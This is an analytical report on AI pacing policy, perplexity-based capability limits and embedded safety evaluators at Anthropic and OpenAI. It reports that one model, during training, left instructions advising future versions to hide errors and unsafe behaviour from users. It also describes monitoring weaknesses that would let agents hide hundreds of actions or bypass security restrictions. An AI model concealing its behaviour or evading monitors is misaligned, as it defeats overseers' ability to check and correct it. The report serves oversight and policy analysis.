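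Rivals kept releasing models while Anthropic waited. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. Astra had been out for only two months, so on this measure Chinese developers were closer to American ones than Amodei says. However, a single index is weak evidence, and American companies have more capable models that they have not released.

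Amodei would address domestic competition with a law that makes every US frontier developer wait. He would address competition from China by restricting exports of advanced chips and preventing the distillation of American models. Zvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes and that the United States has other ways to restrain China, so he does not consider competition a strong objection even to a pause.

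The New Indian Express is more sceptical and draws on a formal model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players decide whether to pause or race. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of AI and how sure they are that the prize exists. Both may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower hurries to catch up. In the newspaper's view, Amodei's plan assumes that China will hurry to catch up. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from doing this, but having fewer chips does not. If that is right, giving Beijing evidence about incidents could do more for pacing than export controls, though real governments have more than two choices and may not believe the evidence.

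WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day the delay was announced. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence that investors did not see the delay as costly.

Verification is the least developed part of the argument. Amodei offers the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, as a model for an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express replies that outsiders cannot measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. A data centre looks the same whether the AI it runs is training a successor or answering users' questions. Governments faced a similar difficulty in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere,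 in outer space and under water but left out underground tests because other countries could not detect them.

An evaluator inside the company can see much more than a satellite can detect. METR estimated Anthropic's rate of improvement, but its range of 1.3 to 3 times is wide. If a company promised to improve no more than twice as fast as before, an estimate that wide could not show whether it was well within the limit or far beyond it. Checking whether a particular training run has started, or whether a model has worked on a particular job, is much easier. A waiting period is therefore easier to verify than a limit on the rate of progress, provided the evaluator can see the records. A foreign government would need the same access to trust the result, and so far neither American nor Chinese companies have offered it to each other's governments.

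Outsiders cannot check the length of Anthropic's present delay. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. An evaluator who recorded the planned date in advance and the actual date later could verify the length of the delay without revealing anything about how the model works.

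## Limits on how capable a model may become

A waiting period doesn't depend on how capable a model is. On 30 November 2026, a few hours after Amodei published his proposals for a law, Altman and Brockman asked the industry to limit capability itself. Their post for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, sets out two principles. First, there should be limits on how far superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, unlike a permanent ban on superintelligence. Second, a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds.

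The thresholds in existing safety frameworks each concern one dangerous skill, such as helping to make a weapon. A limit on general capability would apply even to a model with no known dangerous skills. Suppose a developer plans a model that will be better than any before it at almost everything but will stay below every dangerous-skill threshold. Its safety framework would let the developer train and release the model with ordinary safeguards. A 90-day waiting period would only delay the model's use in building its successor. Under a general limit, the developer could not build the model until it had met the agreed conditions, however long that took.

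A general limit on capability would not slow a developer that was still below it, but an agreement could also limit the speed of progress. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers could agree to cap yearly growth in capability. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued this September that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

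### Control without understanding

Altman and Brockman start from the value judgement that people should keep control of their own future. They claim that an AI system vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, even if it is perfectly aligned. If that is right, better alignment alone cannot remove the danger, and developers also have to limit capability together, because otherwise the more cautious companies would fall behind.

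The claim about perfect alignment is the step most open to dispute, because people control many things they do not fully understand. Scientists still debate how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, but an anaesthetist can measure the dose, watch the patient and adjust. No grandmaster can explain every move of the best chess programs, but those moves affect only the game, and anyone can close the program. A hospital board that cannot judge a surgeon's technique can compare death rates, ask another surgeon's opinion and dismiss the surgeon in question.

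Control in these cases comes from predictable effects, a narrow reach or a second expert who can check the work. A superintelligent system with access to much of the economy might have none of these safeguards. It would do things nobody had seen before, and only other AI systems could check its work. But the danger comes from the system's reach as well as its intelligence. If an equally capable system could only write mathematical proofs, and simple software checked each one, people could use it safely without following the proofs. Restricting what a system can reach is therefore a partial alternative to limiting its capability, although a more capable system is more likely to get around the restrictions.

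Much also depends on what "perfectly aligned" means. If it includes stopping when told to, people can always stop the system. The system would presumably also try to keep them in control by explaining its plans and offering choices they could understand. But people might still no longer make the real decisions. Suppose the system submits a 10,000-page analysis proposing a new design for a country's electricity market. If its last 50 proposals worked, ministers will probably approve this one without being able to say what a bad proposal would look like. The system would then be making the decision in practice, even though ministers could still refuse. Altman and Brockman seem to have something like this in mind, since Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that both reject a gradual handover of control to AI. Altman wants companies to prevent intentional transfers as well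 as accidental ones.

The argument for a limit is stronger if it does not assume perfect alignment. Developers who do not understand a system cannot confirm that it is aligned, because a system that had only learned to look aligned might pass the same tests. This is a good reason to limit capability until the tests improve. Even perfect alignment would leave a different problem, which governments could partly address by reserving certain decisions for people.

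### How perplexity works

A limit on general capability requires a measure of general capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, and calls it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

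perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. If the model gave the tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are about 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386, and their average is 1.040. The perplexity is exp(1.040), or about 2.83, compared with 1 for a perfect score. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens.

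Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This was the first time the company had done so, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). Pachocki gives log-perplexity, which is the average before the final step (1.040 in the example). Some news reports call his figures perplexity, but perplexity cannot be below 1. The table converts his figures to perplexity on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

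| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model used on open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | A rapid series of groundbreaking results |
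| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities and that later techniques, such as reinforcement learning, mostly draw them out. He attributes the sharp improvement in scores in 2026 mainly to long-term research and computing power, and less to automation. But he thinks AI could produce a flood of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics, and he does not expect alignment and monitoring to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree not to exceed a capability limit until monitoring reaches a specified milestone.

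Perplexity has a clear advantage over tests of dangerous skills because a developer can measure it throughout pretraining and often forecast it from smaller runs, and so could stop training before the model crosses a limit. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it, as happened with Astra's possible Critical capability.

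Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, so forecasting the score does not reveal which skills a model will have. This supports a limit on general capability, since tests for known dangers may miss a new one, but it also means nobody can say with confidence where to set the limit. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the better score may not have caused the jump in mathematical ability, because OpenAI's models were improving in many ways at once.

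### Whether perplexity can support a shared standard

A model's score depends on the text used to test it. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. Similarly, a model trained mainly on biology papers might predict OpenAI's code badly and still be dangerous in biology. A shared test would need many kinds of text, and developers would have to agree on how much weight to give each kind.

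The score also depends on the tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 400-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of the negative logarithms) of 80. If one model's tokeniser divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's divides it into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. That gap of 0.20 is almost as large as OpenAI's improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76.

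Developers can solve this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which does not depend on the tokeniser. In the example, both models would score 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure when he published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for his company's MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures are comparable only because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test text.

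OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi reports a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. The newer tokeniser tends to split text into fewer tokens, so an uncorrected graph would probably understate progress over that period. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI has little held-out data.

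If the test text gets into the training data, a model can score well by remembering it, which is called contamination. OpenAI's use of private code makes this less likely, but every company that receives the text for comparison could leak it or train on it. With a limit, contamination would err on the side of caution, because it would make a model appear closer to the limit than it is. The more serious danger is that a developer near the limit worsens its model's score on purpose, for example by leaving code out of pretraining and adding it after the official measurement.

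The biggest weakness is that perplexity doesn't reflect most progress made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its score. The score also doesn't reflect the tools an agent can use. Zvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 therefore came from later training and reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, OpenAI could still have built nearly everything it released in those years, including its reasoning models.

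OpenAI's answer is to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. A standard might limit the base model by its perplexity and the finished agent by tests of what it can do. But models soon reach the top score on any fixed set of tasks, which is why Pachocki turned to perplexity, and the tests of the agent would have the same weakness.

The size of an improvement is also hard to interpret. Some text is unpredictable, so even an ideal model could not reach a log-perplexity of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. If that value is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss (0.07 ÷ 0.16). If it is 0.30, the same fall removes only 15 per cent (0.07 ÷ 0.46). The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a similar point about benchmarks, which can show that one model is better than another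 but not how much better. Developers can use a ranking to establish that a model has crossed a limit, but not to decide how far apart successive limits should be.

PYMNTS also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score does not prove a model's answers are accurate. This objection matters less for a limit on capability, because an inaccurate model can still be dangerous. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called perplexity a natural measure for many possible limits. A colleague of hers considers it a much better measure than computing power, because developers now get more capability from the same amount of computing. These points make perplexity useful as part of a shared standard but a poor basis for one on its own.

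### The first limit

OpenAI's models have become harder to monitor as they have improved, so OpenAI wants monitorability to determine whether developers may pass the first threshold. Pachocki expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well between 0.68 and 0.70, where he also expects models to recognise more often that they are being tested or trained. An example of his milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. According to NDTV Profit (2026), Altman said that monitorability and alignment would limit progress in the immediate term, and that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become.

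The choice is sensible, since most other evidence of safety depends on seeing what a model does. But a developer would need to prove that its monitors work on a model it is not yet allowed to build. It could test them only on models just below the limit and argue that the results will hold above it. If monitorability can drop suddenly between one model and the next, that argument is weak, so the first step past the limit would have to be small.

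Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea", and most of the details are missing. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki gave no date, and he offered his range of 0.68 to 0.70 as a forecast of new abilities, not as a proposed limit. According to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), he also left open how to measure the monitoring milestone and who would verify it.

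Perplexity also does not measure AI capability relative to people, which Altman and Brockman's first principle would limit. Pachocki's essay gives no human score, and a person's skill at guessing the next token would reveal little about their ability to supervise an AI system. Altman and Brockman also do not explain how human abilities would grow. If those abilities include what people can do with AI assistants, each better model could raise the limit for the next.

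Any agreement would also need the other developers to take part. Zvi reports that Anthropic prefers tests of capability and had not published comparable scores, though he thinks the rules following its stock market listing may prevent it from publishing them before 14 December. Hindustan Times questions whether developers of open-weight models would accept a cap. InfoCom notes that outsiders currently cannot verify even OpenAI's scores, because the test text is the company's internal code.

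## Outside evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's, so they could check claims that other outsiders have to take on trust, such as OpenAI's perplexity scores. Amodei and Altman promised in September to admit such evaluators. By early December, Anthropic had given one team roughly that level of access, while OpenAI had signed narrower agreements with four organisations.

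### How embedding differs from other outside checks

Most outside evaluators used to start work near the end of development. A pre-release tester receives a finished or nearly finished model shortly before launch and looks for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June and for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes similar work, defining third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety.

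Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the final model is not enough. Apollo cites the dangers of internal use and of models that recognise tests, and points out that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures as well as its models. It adds that final tests could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion. This is hard to dispute, because no pre-release tester would have received the research prototype mainly responsible.

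If a company's monitors stopped working for a week while agents were running internally, a pre-release tester would not find out, because they see only the model. A contractor repairing the monitors probably would, but would normally report only to the company. An auditor checking the company against an agreed standard would find the gap if the standard required continuous monitoring and the records were complete. A government inspector could demand the records by law. An embedded evaluator might notice the gap while working alongside the monitoring team, and could tell the public if the agreement with the company allowed it.

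Embedded evaluators do not yet have an agreed standard like the ones auditors use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's specific safety claims, which would make their role more like an auditor's. METR's early work was less like an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes it as a series of informal pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and calls for evaluators with formal arrangements and firm commitments on access.

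Government testers, too, sometimes work by invitation rather than as inspectors. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test the company's systems under voluntary agreements. The American centre found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, in certain circumstances, could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using.

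### Who selects and pays the evaluators

An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, what it may see, whom it may interview and who decides what it publishes. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

A developer that disliked METR's findings could not cut its income. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. It relies on donations from foundations such as the Packard Foundation and from the UK AI Security Institute, and reported raising commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August.

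The developer could still refuse to let METR back in, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost" (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an investigation published in The Indian Express).

The same investigation provides evidence that this affects what evaluators write. After METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face intrusion, they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from these changes and OpenAI's redactions of confidential information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and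 redacting. This worry could influence the report without any threat from OpenAI, and readers know about it only because the two organisations disclosed it.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter setting out minimum conditions for this work. They want evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies and be safe from retaliation. These conditions would give evaluators more freedom once they are inside, but a company could still choose evaluators it expected to be lenient.

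### The dispute over publication

In September Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's position appeared to have changed in some of the talks.

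Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said its standard practice was to redact confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a company can decide for itself what is confidential, it could use such a contract to block publication of findings without a formal veto.

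The companies' main worry is that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The worry has some basis. METR works with several competitors, and it disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. But an employee who watched every interview would also learn who said what. Another person told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect may be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

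### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced an arrangement with METR that meets much of this.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture (the design of the neural network).

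METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly describe and dispute those redactions as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations in its report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

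The exclusion of model architecture could matter a great deal. If Anthropic changed the design of the network and a new model wrote down much less of its reasoning as a result, METR could measure the decline in monitorability, but it could not examine the cause or judge whether the next model would be worse. METR would be free to say publicly that something important was missing, but readers would have to decide how much to worry without knowing what it was.

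Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR has similar publication rights to the middle tier but far more access.

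SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological security, is in the lowest tier. It has published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. CNA reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. For now, Anthropic can block a SecureBio review even if it finds the company's weapons assessment too optimistic.

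In September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator. The two companies had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. In mid-October they were still working on an arrangement that would include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Anthropic said all its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

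### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments on 16 November. ITPro quotes the company as saying the work also supports its commitment to independent assessment under the Accord. Each of the four organisations has a different task.

Apollo has the broadest assignment. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for subversion, which means attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or control mechanisms or those of its successors. OpenAI had already found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

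Apollo will test four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not encourage subversion.
- Demanding tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can check the first claim by examining training data and rewards, but to check the third it needs records of what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them. If Apollo found the fourth claim to be false, records showing no attempts would be weak support for the third, because the monitors might have missed them.

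METR is assigned to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It can set its own priorities within that run, sample saved versions of the model and read the monitoring records. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of this work and of a second assessment, covering OpenAI's monitoring, on which OpenAI and METR had reached only preliminary agreement. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

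The research lab Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after pretraining. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network), will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's results. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make the models safer, and it plans to publish some of what it learns, but an organisation that works mainly for OpenAI's researchers is a poor source of independent judgement about them.

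Of the four, Apollo has published the most detailed terms, so the table uses them to represent OpenAI's programme. The condition on code and infrastructure is METR's description of the ideal, quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR proposed the other conditions on 14 October.

| METR's condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
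|---|---|---|
| Access to code and infrastructure like that of an employee studying similar questions | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, except for model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information | Relevant code, data and model versions, for agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
| Private interviews with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff only; Apollo may suggest others |
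| Prompt publication | No prior approval, but Anthropic may require narrow redactions | Two reports, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Openness about limits on access | METR will describe them | Apollo may describe them, including questions it could not assess |
| Openness about redactions | METR may describe and dispute them | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

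The two arrangements are most similar on openness. OpenAI may not withhold data or demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers what it could not examine. The arrangements differ most on interviews. If an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Suppose such an employee says that a monitor did not cover some of the company's internal use. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it from other evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. These rules stop Apollo from publishing a false rumour. They probably also reveal to OpenAI who raised the concern, and many employees would keep quiet for that reason.

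### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, gives OpenAI's account of what it delivered. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson said that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom the company has not approved.

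Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, replied that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company also dictates different terms to each assessor. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four organisations credible, but he concludes that the agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the Accord but not the promise.

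The critics are right that the programme falls short of what Altman promised. An ordinary employee can hear a colleague's concerns without approval, and can usually read far more than the evidence for a few agreed claims. OpenAI could fairly say that no earlier outside tester had this much access to its training, and that a four-month pilot is a reasonable way to begin. But because Altman did not promise a pilot, that defence does not answer the critics.

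In early December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo could perhaps say something about the first of its four claims but hardly anything about internal use. Such a narrow scope would also be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's announcement, which offered Apollo a selection of public and unreleased models in the first stage alone. Apollo could complain publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its assessment, but that right does not compel OpenAI to widen access.

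OpenAI had by then also dismissed three employees who worked on safety, all of whom later said they feared the company was retreating from its commitment to embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. NPR's report gives no reason for the dismissals, so it does not establish that OpenAI punished anyone for helping evaluators. Dismissed employees may also judge their former employer harshly. But the timing was bad for the programme, because staff who suspect a connection will be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Private interviews and protection from retaliation would matter most in this situation.

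### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI agreed in principle to independent evaluation when they signed the Accord, but none appears to have announced embedded evaluators by early December. The Accord does not specify how the evaluations should work, so the companies can claim to be preparing to comply.

Google and Meta have already allowed some deeper outside review. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they let METR test internal models and read the models' chains of thought for a report it published in May on the risk that AI agents would intentionally cause harm inside a company. The four also let METR review unpublished evidence about how they control their agents. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company could then decide which of its unpublished evidence METR could disclose, but it had no editorial control. These terms resemble the ones Anthropic has now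 accepted, except that no METR staff were based at the companies.

xAI has given METR access to its models and free use of them, but it was not among the four companies in that report. Musk's suggestion that developers test one another's models would supply assessors with excellent technical knowledge. However, a rival has an interest in finding fault, and its staff would be the last people to whom a company wanted to show its trade secrets.

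### What evaluators have published

The fullest published result of an embedded evaluation comes from the three-week exercise at OpenAI, where METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the company's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The researchers also found a potential way for OpenAI's programming agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. Both findings bear directly on loss of control, and someone with access only to the finished model would probably not have made either.

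OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The exercise began on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, and covered only the monitoring in place on or before that date. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the tests, so the results provide little evidence of how good the monitoring is now.

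The terms were much stricter than those Apollo and METR have since obtained. An escort accompanied the two researchers on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not say where it had done so. The public therefore learned that serious weaknesses existed but had little way to judge how serious they were. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more open, and both of the autumn's arrangements are more open about redactions.

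Their earlier investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much such work depends on time and records. OpenAI at first offered the three researchers two days, but they ended up with six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

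METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The November review contains METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Anthropic made a narrow redaction to that review, but it removed most of the best evidence. METR began this work before Anthropic announced the embedded team, so the reviews are not a full test of the new terms. Apollo's two reports on OpenAI are unlikely to appear before the spring of 2027, because its assessment alone takes four months.

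### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is partly apt. Like resident examiners, METR's team can learn how the company works in practice, including where staff depart from written procedures, and can follow up an odd answer the next day instead of the next year.

The comparison with bank examiners is weaker on staffing. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

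A rough calculation supports him. After the July intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Six people working 40 hours a week would need nearly ten weeks to read that many at one minute per run (141,006 ÷ 60 ÷ 240 ≈ 9.8), and the record of a long task takes far more than a minute to read. METR therefore has to take samples or rely on AI to do the reading, and the Hugging Face investigation showed how unreliable that can be. Six people can still answer a narrow question well, such as whether Anthropic observed its 14-day waiting period, so the team's size matters most for broad assurances that nothing has gone wrong.

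The largest difference is legal power. A bank does not choose its examiners and cannot send them away, and US regulators can demand its records and order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR has no such power over Anthropic. Anthropic could end the arrangement or deny a request, risking only its reputation. Apollo warns in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. Neither developer has promised to stop a training run because an evaluator objects.

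METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it can publish its findings and tell readers when Anthropic has removed something. Bank regulators usually keep examination reports confidential, partly because bad news could cause a run on the bank. But METR has to rely largely on publication where bank regulators can use legal powers. If METR concluded that a training run was unsafe, it could warn the public, and customers, investors or lawmakers might then put pressure on Anthropic, but the training could be finished by then.

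## Voluntary agreements and how well companies have kept them

Anthropic promised to give METR access, and OpenAI promised to give Apollo access, but no law requires either company to do so. Most of the other measures described so far also depend on promises. Developers made some of these promises jointly in 2023, 2024 and 2026, and outside researchers have tried to measure how well the companies kept the earlier ones.

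### From good intentions to contracts

A statement of intent describes what a company favours or hopes to do. When Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, he approved of slowing down but did not commit to doing anything himself. A unilateral commitment is a public promise by one company about its own conduct, such as Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. The company can change it alone, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge. In a joint agreement, several companies make the same promise at once. A company that leaves has to explain itself to the others, but they cannot take it to court as they could if it had broken a contract.

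People can disagree about whether a company has made a commitment or only stated an intention. Altman's offer of "employee-like access" sounded like a commitment, but OpenAI has treated it more as something it intends to do in stages.

Contracts are the strongest of these promises, but they protect only those who sign them. The evaluator's contract that Reuters saw protects the company's secrets and gives the public no rights. A contract could also restrict the developer, for example by requiring it to pay a large sum to a research fund if it started a training run before an agreed date.

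### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

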